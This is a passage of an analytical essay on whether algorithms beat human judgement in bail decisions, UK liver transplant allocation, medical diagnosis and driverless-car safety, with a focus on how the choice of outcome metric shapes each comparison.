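Rearrest is closer than attendance to what most people mean by public safety, but the records are less accurate. A court knows who failed to appear, but arrests give a distorted count of crimes, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites research showing that the distortion is not random. If police patrol a neighbourhood more heavily, a defendant who lives there is more likely to be rearrested than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. An algorithm trained on arrests will rate him a greater risk, and later arrest records will seem to confirm the rating.

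The distortion seems to depend on the kind of crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato and colleagues studied arrests for violent offences and found that the racial gap in the chance of arrest varied in size and even in direction with the circumstances of the crime. In later work (2024), they adjusted for crimes that victims never reported and for differences between the crimes, and the remaining racial gaps were small. This makes the figures for violent rearrest more credible for comparing groups, although many violent crimes still lead to no arrest. It is less reassuring about rearrests in general, because about a quarter of the New York defendants faced drug charges, and drug arrests probably depend more on where the police look.

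Even a perfect count of arrests could exaggerate how much crime detention prevents. If a court jails a drug seller, another may take his place, and the number of crimes may hardly change. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that it does not affect their main result, since jailing one defendant does not lead someone else to miss a court date.

### Who chose the aim?

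Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on missed court dates because the New York legislature had already required judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk of flight. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 digest of the research, describes the rule as applying only to non-felony cases. Even this narrower rule would cover most defendants in the data.

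This is a strong point against the defenders. New York law gave judges no moral discretion to jail a defendant to teach him a lesson, so the algorithm would not have taken any such discretion away. Elected lawmakers had decided what bail decisions were for, and they arguably had a better claim to decide it than a judge or a programmer.

The law named an aim but did not specify how great a risk of flight would justify jail. The wide gap in release rates between lenient and strict judges suggests that they accepted different levels of risk. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the issue by having the algorithm release the same share of defendants as the judges did overall. That is a reasonable way to compare the algorithm with the judges, but a city that adopted it would have to decide whether its judges' average release rate was the right one.

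Missed court dates are also only a proxy for flight. A defendant who left the state to avoid trial and one who overslept both count as failing to appear. A judge who can tell them apart may release the second and accept a missed court date, which would count as a mistake under this metric. The data do not show how often this happens, but it seems unlikely to explain why judges jailed so many defendants with a low risk of missing court for any reason.

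Lawmakers can also change what bail decisions are meant to achieve. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note that New York significantly changed its conditions for setting bail in 2019, and they leave open how far findings from 2008 to 2013 apply to the new system. When the reform took effect in January 2020, *Yale Scientific* reported that people arrested for nonviolent crimes could go free without posting bail, whatever their predicted risk. For the cases the reform covered, legislators had decided that a defendant should not lose money or liberty even over an accurate prediction of a missed court date. They have amended the law since then. The older figures therefore do not show what is lost by leaving bail to New York's judges today.

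### When is a judge's decision a mistake?

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with all judges together, implicitly assuming that judges shared the same aims and had equally useful private information. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), the economist Ashesh Rambachan tried to avoid these assumptions by examining each judge separately. He looked for any set of values, and any private information, that could justify the judge's decisions. If he found none, he concluded that the judge made systematic prediction mistakes, meaning that her decisions did not fit the defendants' real risks.

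His first result helps the defenders. If everything in a defendant's file may matter to a judge for its own sake, and not only as evidence of what the defendant will do, then any pattern of decisions fits some set of values, and no amount of data can prove a mistake. To show that judges make mistakes, a researcher must first rule out some of the reasons a judge might have. For example, the researcher might allow that a judge wants to be gentler with young people, but assume that past missed dates matter to her only because they help to predict future ones.

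Once the researcher has taken such a view, the test is demanding. It compares defendants of the same race and age group who appear before one judge. She has ranked them wrongly if some of those she released missed court more often than some of those she jailed could have if released. The decisions of more lenient judges set an upper limit on how often the jailed group could have missed court.

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. At least 20 percent of these judges made systematic mistakes, and the estimate rose to 32 percent when the researchers allowed for judges caring directly about race and whether the charge was a felony. Rambachan (2024), the journal version, reports the same 20 percent minimum. The true share could be much higher, because the test resolves doubts in the judges' favor wherever possible. When Rambachan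 and Ludwig counted either a missed date or a rearrest as the bad outcome, at least 64 percent of the judges failed the test.

The judges' largest mistakes were all about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The judges treated very safe and very risky people too similarly. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the range.

A judge could still fail the test for a humane reason. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances, which are missing from the data, could affect both the risk and the harm of detention. For example, a mother with nobody to look after her small children is more likely than most to miss a court date, but jailing her would also do more damage than usual. A judge who releases her may have predicted the risk accurately. Such cases would have to be common and fall in particular parts of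 a judge's caseload to account for the whole result, but researchers cannot rule them out with these data.

Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The result depended on how much weight they gave to the harm of a needless detention. The rule did better than the judges at most weights, but between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale it did no better or worse, on a cautious estimate of how each would perform. Rambachan found that giving the rule every decision could make results up to 25 percent worse at some weights, even though these judges had already failed his test. When the rule decided only the highest-risk and lowest-risk cases, it did at least as well as the judges at every weight he considered, and up to 20 percent better at some.

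These findings are consistent with the larger gains in the earlier study. Kleinberg and colleagues made their algorithm release as many people as the judges did, so it could outperform them only by choosing better whom to release. Rambachan's rule also decides how many people to release, and he evaluates it using cautious estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Defenders of human decisions can fairly cite his result against full automation, but it is much weaker support for keeping judges in charge of the safest and riskiest defendants, where a limited rule does at least as well as judges whatever the weight.

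### Judges who override a risk score

Judges in the New York data had only a simple six-question checklist. Angelova and colleagues, who found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, studied judges who had a fuller risk score. In the large mid-Atlantic city they studied, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and past convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

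Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. They too had to deal with selective labels. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere between 0 and 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well or that every one would have misbehaved.

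They narrowed this range using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They plotted the rate of misconduct among each judge's defendants against the share that judge released, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants, and they repeated the step for groups with lower risk scores. The method is reasonable in this city because many judges already released nearly everyone, so the line did not extend far. Still, the 90 percent figure is an estimate that depends on extending the line.

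On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Almost 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, and became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. About 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have. In a survey, these judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money.

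This is evidence that some people can add value to a bail decision, even by the algorithm's own standard. But a court would find it hard to act on, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too uncertain to show who belongs to the better 10 percent. The study also measures skill only by misconduct. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge who pursued some other aim would look unskilled even if they predicted misconduct well. They think this is unlikely to explain the judges' apparent lack of skill, because the law in that city permitted no other aim and the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests taken separately.

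### What happens when courts use algorithms

The large gains in the New York study come from a simulation in which judges always follow the algorithm. Judges in real courts sometimes depart from it, and their reasons for following it may have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

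Courts can also influence judges by how they present the same prediction. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, explains that recommendations changed what judges did even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

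Her finding weakens one of the arguments in the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they looked for indirect evidence that judges were not already taking such things into account. They used a 1981 experiment in which eight of 16 Philadelphia judges received bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Those eight judges' decisions matched the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. But the judges may have followed them because it was safer for their careers, in which case the experiment shows little about whether their earlier decisions were mistakes.

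These field studies test algorithmic advice to judges, not decisions by an algorithm alone, so they cannot confirm or refute the simulated gains. But they suggest that a court should not expect all of those gains if it gives judges risk scores and leaves the final decision to them.

### What bail records leave out

None of these comparisons measures what jail does to the people in it. Kleinberg and colleagues mention that detention takes away defendants' freedom, affects their families, makes conviction more likely and reduces their chances of finding work later. The average jail stay in New York City was about two months. Their calculations include only the number of people detained, so an algorithm that jailed the same number as the judges did, but different people, could do more or less harm.

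Counting the unmeasured harm of detention would not necessarily favour the judges. They may have released some people because jail would have hurt them badly, but they also jailed many defendants who were likely to come to court. The uncertainty matters less if a city uses the algorithm to reduce the detention rate from 26.4 to 15.4 percent. Detention would then have to be about 70 percent more harmful, on average, for the people the algorithm jails than for those the judges jail now for the total harm to be equal.

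People value some things about human decisions besides the outcomes. A defendant may want someone to listen to him before deciding whether he goes to jail, even if listening makes the decision no more accurate. That is a serious reason to reserve bail for humans, but it applies only where judges listen. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video from the local jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. Replacing that judge would take away very little of the defendant's chance to be heard. People who favor human judges can ask for better hearings, but they would then be arguing for a practice that these defendants do not yet have.

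Another objection rests on the presumption of innocence. Yale Scientific quotes Julia Dressel, a computer scientist who has studied risk scores, as saying of pretrial decisions that "we shouldn't sacrifice anyone's liberty until they've had a fair trial". On this view, it is wrong to jail someone because many people like him missed court, however accurate the prediction. But judges also jail people for what they might do, and their predictions are worse. The objection applies to detention before trial, whoever orders it, and someone who holds it has reason to want as few people as possible in jail awaiting trial. In the New York simulation, the algorithm could jail about 40% fewer people than the judges did without any more missed court dates.

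## Is more survival always the better medical decision?

Anyone who scores medical decisions by survival has to decide whose survival counts, over how many years, and whether a longer life is worth the pain or disability that may come with it. Survival still looks like a safer metric than missed court dates or rearrests, because hospitals seldom record a death by mistake and deaths matter regardless of the law. But even if an AI system's decisions kept more patients alive than doctors' decisions did, a defender of human decisions could dispute how those questions were answered.

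### A formula for sharing out livers

About 700 people in the United Kingdom are waiting for a liver at any one time. BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that 69 people died in one year before they could get one. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the national waiting list, has ranked most adults on it using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. The formula covers livers from donors who died when their brains stopped working. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped go to a transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

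The 2021 methods paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* defines the score as a patient's predicted five-year survival with a particular liver minus their predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. Written out, this is

score = ∫₀⁵ T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ W(t) dt,

where T(t) is the probability that the patient is alive t years after receiving the liver, and W(t) is the probability that they are alive after t years without it. Each integral gives the average time the patient would live out of the next five years, which researchers usually express in days. When a liver becomes available, the compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

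The score is based on fairly ordinary statistics. Its builders used Cox regression, a method from the 1970s that estimates how much each characteristic, such as age or blood bilirubin, raises or lowers a person's risk of dying. They fitted one model to 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and another to 3,484 transplants from the same years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the score AI in the sense that it came from data and is too complex for a doctor or patient to follow in their head. A reader who replied to them thought that calling it AI was misleading even in that sense.

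We can use the score to test the argument about metrics, whatever people call the score, because the argument is about what a system predicts, not how it predicts it. A much more powerful model with the same five-year target would rank patients by the same quantity, only more accurately.

The builders also faced the problem of selective labels. Nobody can observe how long a transplanted patient would have lived on the list, and doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients first. If the builders had ignored this, waiting would have looked safer than it is. They therefore gave extra weight to people who stayed on the list but resembled those who had left it for a transplant. They could do less about the shortage of records on untransplanted patients in their third, fourth and fifth years on the list, because most patients have had a transplant, died or left for some other reason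 within two years of joining.

### Did fewer people die?

Before 2018, donor livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre offered them to its own patients by estimated need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared this system with the benefit-based scheme that replaced it. In its first two years, the new scheme succeeded by its designers' standards. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant was no worse.

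Those standards were sensible. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of transplant policy, explains that the UK judges a scheme by survival from when patients join the waiting list, as well as by survival after the operation. A centre judged only on survival after surgery could improve its figures by choosing the fittest patients and letting the sickest die untreated.

The later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) follows adults who joined the waiting list for a non-emergency transplant.

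| Joined the list in | Died or became too ill within a year | Had a transplant within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–17 | 10–11% | 65–71% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% |

Within a year, 64 of the 2018/19 patients had died or become too ill, compared with about 108 if they had fared as badly as earlier patients. By the same calculation, the number was about 26 lower than expected for 2023/24 and about 5 higher for 2020/21, the first year of the pandemic. The gain almost disappears when outcomes are measured over two years. The share who died or became too ill was 12 to 14 percent before the scheme and 11 to 14 percent among those who joined from 2020/21 onwards.

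These figures don't show how much of the change came from the score. More patients had transplants in the score's first year and fewer have had them since the pandemic, which would have reduced deaths and then increased them under any ranking. The scheme also began sharing livers nationally when it began using the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing explains part of the early improvement, because it let livers reach very sick patients in regions that had been short of them. The score probably saved some lives, but the records can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

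### Why the score favours older patients

Researchers later applied the score to synthetic data combined with the records of 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit. By standard measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, yet their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group.

Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. With a transplant, the two groups had nearly the same predicted survival, 1,599 and 1,573 days. The maximum is five years, or 1,826 days, and most people who get a liver come close to it. The formula therefore doesn't reflect that a 30-year-old may live another 35 years after the operation and a 62-year-old another 14.

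Some older patients could therefore score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score as high. The allocation systems in the United States and Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not favour patients by age in this way.

An invented example shows what the five-year limit does. Suppose two patients could use the same liver.

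| Average years of life | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with transplant | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| **Gain over five years** | **1.6** | **2.8** |
| Whole life, with transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Whole life, without | 4 | 2 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **31** | **12** |

The older patient gains more survival over five years and gets the liver. Under the same predictions, the younger patient's gain over a lifetime is more than twice the older patient's.

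The example also has a break-even weight. Of the younger patient's gain, 29.4 years come after the fifth year, against 9.2 for the older patient. If k is the value of a year after the fifth compared with a year before it, the two patients have equal claims when

1.6 + 29.4k = 2.8 + 9.2k,

which gives a k of about 0.06. Anyone who thinks a later year is worth more than 6 percent of an earlier one should give the liver to the 30-year-old. The five-year limit sets k at zero, a value that hardly anyone would defend if asked directly.

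A patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In its response to the official consultation, which Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group warned that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that a young person who waits for years may lose the chance to start a career or a family. The developers had chosen five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one. The five-year limit is a clear case of what Wang and colleagues call target-construct mismatch.

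Before the score came in, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60, according to BBC News. By the time of its report, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer. A longer wait can be fair if the patient can safely wait while someone close to death goes first. But Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful operation less likely.

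Real patients differ less than the two in the example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, over a period much longer than five years. Transplants added 6.43 years for patients aged 30 to 49 and 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69. Patients aged 18 to 29 gained only 4.93 years, partly because, without a transplant, they lived longer than older patients did. These averages come from limited follow-up, so they leave out the later decades in which younger patients would gain most. Still, they suggest that a longer horizon might only narrow older patients' advantage without reversing it for everyone.

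A lifetime horizon would be a moral choice too. It would favour the young in most close cases, and some people think that a 62-year-old who will die this year without a transplant has a stronger claim than a 30-year-old who can live three more years without one, however long each might live after receiving one. Statisticians also couldn't estimate lifetime gains very well, because few patients remain on the list for more than two years without a transplant. The limit is partly a response to this lack of evidence, but it has the same effect as a policy on age.

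This matters a great deal when estimating what is lost by reserving decisions for people. Suppose a doctor in the invented example gave the liver to the 30-year-old. That decision would lose 1.2 years of life as measured by the score, so a study that scored doctors against the formula would count it as a mistake, even though it would gain 19 years measured over a lifetime.

That doesn't make the doctor a better decision-maker than every possible algorithm. A formula with a longer horizon would also have chosen the 30-year-old, and would do so in every similar case. Younger patients also waited longer before 2018, so the waiting times from that period are no evidence that doctors were quietly correcting for the years a young patient stood to gain.

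### Fewer life-years for a fairer share

The first version of the score was also faulty because it used separate waiting-list models for people with and without liver cancer. These predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

In 2021 statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* to find a replacement, with data on 1,194 registrations and 559 donors from the scheme's first year. The results paper reports deaths, total years of life and the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first. The working group rejected the four versions that produced the most life, between 4,067 and 4,131 patient-years, because they ranked a cancer patient first for no more than 5 percent of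 livers, although cancer patients made up 21 percent of the waiting list. It also rejected two versions that ranked a cancer patient first for 23 or 24 percent of livers.

The group of doctors and statisticians recommended the version that put cancer patients first for 15 percent of livers. That version produced 3,886 patient-years, about 6 percent fewer than the highest total, with almost the same number of expected deaths, at 48 against 51. The group accepted fewer years of life to get what it considered a fairer distribution.

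The group also had technical reasons. The doctors found some of the survival curves implausible, and a model that makes cancer look protective is a poor basis for denying cancer patients a liver. But the group rejected the four versions by judging that cancer patients got too small a share of the offers, and nobody can make that judgement from survival data alone. The recommended version also gave 252 livers to people aged 60 or over, compared with the 213 they had actually received, because cancer patients tend to be older. The group noted this effect and recommended the version anyway. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022.

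Even the people who built a score to maximize survival did not base it on survival alone. In a technical paper, they gave weight to fairness between diseases, and much less to fairness between ages.

### What supporters of the scheme reply

Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the scheme must prevent deaths on the list and give livers to "those who are most in need". Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. The simulations show that he is right. Because there are too few livers, a critic who wants young people to wait less must accept that some older people will wait longer and that some of them will die.

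Supporters can also reply that the earlier system used a formula too. Doctors assessed need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score, which predicts a patient's risk of death from a few blood tests. The reader who replied to Narayanan and colleagues made this point and asked whether they objected to the new rule only because it had more variables. The old score left out how many years a young patient might gain and everything that happened after the operation. The evidence from 2018 therefore compares a newer formula with an older one that doctors applied within their own hospitals, rather than an algorithm with free moral judgement.

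This weakens the case for returning to the old system more than it weakens the criticism of the five-year limit, because a criticism of a metric can be sound even if the previous metric had the same fault. The old system did give doctors some discretion, since each centre chose among its own patients, but it also made a patient's chances depend on where they lived.

Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped are a better example of how doctors use discretion, because centres still allocate these themselves. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. Its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, calls these livers a "lifeline" for some patients because they let doctors help people whom the national score places at a disadvantage. This is a real benefit of leaving a decision with people, and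 a survival metric would not record most of it. But the statement is testimony from one group of patients. Another group may have lost livers to them, and the statement gives no figures for either.

### The official review

The critics have mostly asked for the score to be improved rather than abolished. Seven patient organizations responded to the scheme's five-year review in April 2025. In their response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they accept that fewer people have died waiting, but ask the reviewers to give more weight to years gained beyond the five-year limit, reconsider how the formula treats age, and publish the calculation in a form patients can understand.

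The organizations also wanted quality of life to count. One patient described an itch so constant that she could hardly sleep, hold a job or do basic tasks at home. Another was too ill to work by the second year of waiting and spent his or her days napping on a sofa. Neither experience lowers predicted survival by much, so these patients score much like those waiting in reasonable comfort. The score omits quality of life, which the organizations admitted is hard to compare across diseases.

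The reviewers had a draft by September 2025. According to PSC Support, they accept in it that the risk of death alone does not capture need. They recommend a need-based score that includes quality of life and more clinical information, and that does not use age as an unadjusted variable. They also recommend simplifying the calculation, giving people a tool to work out their own priority, and introducing appeals immediately. Narayanan and colleagues had reported that doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal against it.

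These recommendations seem to change the aim of the scheme as well as the number of years in the formula. A score based on need measures how badly off patients are without a transplant, whereas the present one is supposed to measure how much they would gain from it. A young patient might rise in the new ranking because she is suffering, but not because she has more life ahead of her.

The appeals process would restore some human judgement, but only in cases that a patient or doctor brings forward. Other patients would still depend on the formula. PSC Support believes patients must be able to see their score in order to appeal it.

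According to the British Liver Trust, the recommendations go to the medical director and senior managers of NHS Blood and Transplant. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still examining what the changes would do, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished the review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, the public page for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for matching livers to patients.

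That was eleven years after the patient group's warning. People can in principle correct a metric, but it is still used to decide cases until they do. PSC Support complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. Officials can sometimes move faster. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that from the following week children would have much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that doctors and families had campaigned against rules under which children waited five times longer than adults.

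### When the patient has no rival

A cancer patient choosing between treatments takes nothing from other patients, so no one has to compare one person's years with another's. But the philosopher and bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that survival can still be the wrong measure. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that used a patient's records to recommend cancer treatments. She described it as ranking treatments by how well they would extend life. But some patients would accept a shorter life for fewer side effects, more time at home or a better chance of keeping some ability they care about.

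Suppose treatment A gives a patient 30 months of life on average, 16 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives 24 months, 4 of them with severe side effects. Let u be the value of a month with severe side effects compared with a good month. Treatment A is then worth 14 + 16u good months, and treatment B is worth 20 + 4u. These are equal when u is 0.5, so a patient who values a month with severe side effects at less than half a good month should choose B. Ranking by survival always puts A first, because it counts every month as a good month (u = 1) for every patient.

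McDougall worried that a system might fix such values in advance and hide them from the people using it. Doctors spent decades moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and a ranking that looked purely scientific could bring that attitude back. She proposed "value-flexible" systems that would find out what a patient cares about and rank the options accordingly, which she thought could help doctors and patients decide together.

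Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* that she had confused AI in general with machine learning and overlooked how large datasets could make treatment more personal. His most important objection was that Watson gave advice and did not make decisions. If a system reports which treatment is likely to extend life the most, a doctor and patient can accept that report and still choose another treatment.

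He is right that a survival prediction leaves the choice open. A ranked list leaves it less open, because its order already reflects a choice about what to aim for. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, Joris Debrabander and Heidi Mertes argued in *Watson, Autonomy and Value Flexibility* (2022) that the way Watson presented its results could affect how autonomously patients decide, even though patients and doctors had the last word. Albright's finding that explicit recommendations swayed bail judges gives this some support from another field.

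A hospital could avoid much of the problem by showing the predicted survival and side effects of each treatment without ranking them, or by asking the patient about u before ranking them. The problem is easier to avoid in cancer treatment than in liver allocation, because each cancer patient can use their own weights, while a national scheme has to use one set for all the patients competing for a liver.

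It follows that the patient should decide how much survival counts, but not that the doctor should choose the treatment. Doctors can be badly wrong about what their patients want. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, cite research in which doctors believed that 71 percent of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, when only 7 percent did. If a system asked each patient what she wanted and predicted the results of each treatment more accurately than a doctor could, it would serve her values better than a doctor who guessed at them. McDougall's argument is a reason not to rank treatments by survival, but it gives little reason to let only humans predict the results.

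### What recent studies of AI and doctors measure

Many studies that report better results for AI than for doctors do not measure survival. One common measure is diagnostic accuracy. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and a comparison group of doctors each started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming the disease. The system was right in about 80 percent of cases, and the doctors, who could not consult colleagues or reference works, in about 20 percent.

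The reply about contested metrics has little force against this result, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and people with very different values all have reason to want the right answer. Objections that the doctors lacked their usual tools or that the cases were unusually hard concern the evidence, not the choice of metric. The study still involves a small value judgment. A more expensive version of the system reached 85.5 percent accuracy, and someone has to decide whether a few more correct diagnoses are worth the extra money and the extra tests for patients.

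In other studies, experts rate a whole consultation. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared AMIE, a conversational system, with 20 primary care doctors in 159 simulated consultations. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors playing the patients did so on 25 of 26. The measures included empathy and honesty, which defenders of human doctors often say narrower tests leave out. The consultations took place by text chat, which suits a language model and is unfamiliar to most doctors, so the result may not hold in an ordinary doctor's surgery. But the study shows that adding a neglected outcome to the metric can increase AI's lead.

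*HealthBench* (2025), from OpenAI, states its weights most explicitly. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 doctors helped create lists of what a good answer should include or avoid. Each item was worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and another AI model marked the answers. The best models scored higher than doctors who wrote answers without AI help. Doctors who tried to improve answers from the newest models at the time did not raise the scores.

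Here the values in the metric come from doctors. A doctor who gives 8 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 3 for clearly explaining a diagnosis is judging how much each matters, and a patient might judge differently. The result shows that models can write answers that meet doctors' stated standards better than many doctors' written answers do, but not what happens to patients who follow the advice.

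Korom and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which covered 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI system that checked their work and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors reviewing the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among these clinicians than among those without it. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in whether patients said they felt better. Many patients at such clinics recover whatever the treatment, so a real benefit may be hard to detect. Still, the reduction in errors doesn't show how much patients benefited.

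Trials of cancer screening follow patients for longer. The Swedish MASAI trial, which published its main results in 2026, assigned more than 100,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI helped radiologists read the scans and selected which ones needed a second reader. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which are often the dangerous ones, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 of every 1,000 in the standard group. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening.

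Even this outcome is a proxy for what the women care about, which is avoiding death from breast cancer and needless treatment. AI-supported screening also found more cancers, and some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Two women who accept every figure in the trial could value the extra detections differently if one most fears a missed cancer and the other most fears unnecessary surgery, but neither has any reason to prefer the less accurate reading of her scan.

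## Can anyone reasonably dispute a lower crash rate?

People who disagree about punishment or how to allocate livers all want to avoid being hit by a car. Driving should therefore be the hardest case for those who defend human decisions by arguing that "better" rests on a contestable metric. Selective labels, which made the bail results uncertain, are also not much of a problem here, because a serious crash usually leaves a record whether a human or an AI was driving.

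Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its latest figures, announced in September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, 95 percent fewer than the 0.21 in its benchmark for human drivers. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 93 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes and 183 injury crashes. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 58 and 1,024.

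### How Waymo makes the comparison

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. They took human crashes from police records and divided them by the miles people drove. They then divided the crashes Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, by the miles Waymo's cars drove.

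Dividing crashes by miles matters because the fleet is growing. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. The method also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has crashed as often per mile as either driver, yet it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

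Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does. In 41 percent of the crashes Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The comparison therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments. The regulator estimates that drivers don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. This correction increases the estimated reduction in injury crashes with Waymo's cars from about 74 percent to 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those figures may understate the difference between its cars and human drivers.

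The adjustment for where the cars drive probably matters more. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, this gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers using police records for the whole urban area, including Oakland, got 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes can explain only a small part of that fivefold difference.

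Both sides of the comparison exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. This keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to ordinary streets.

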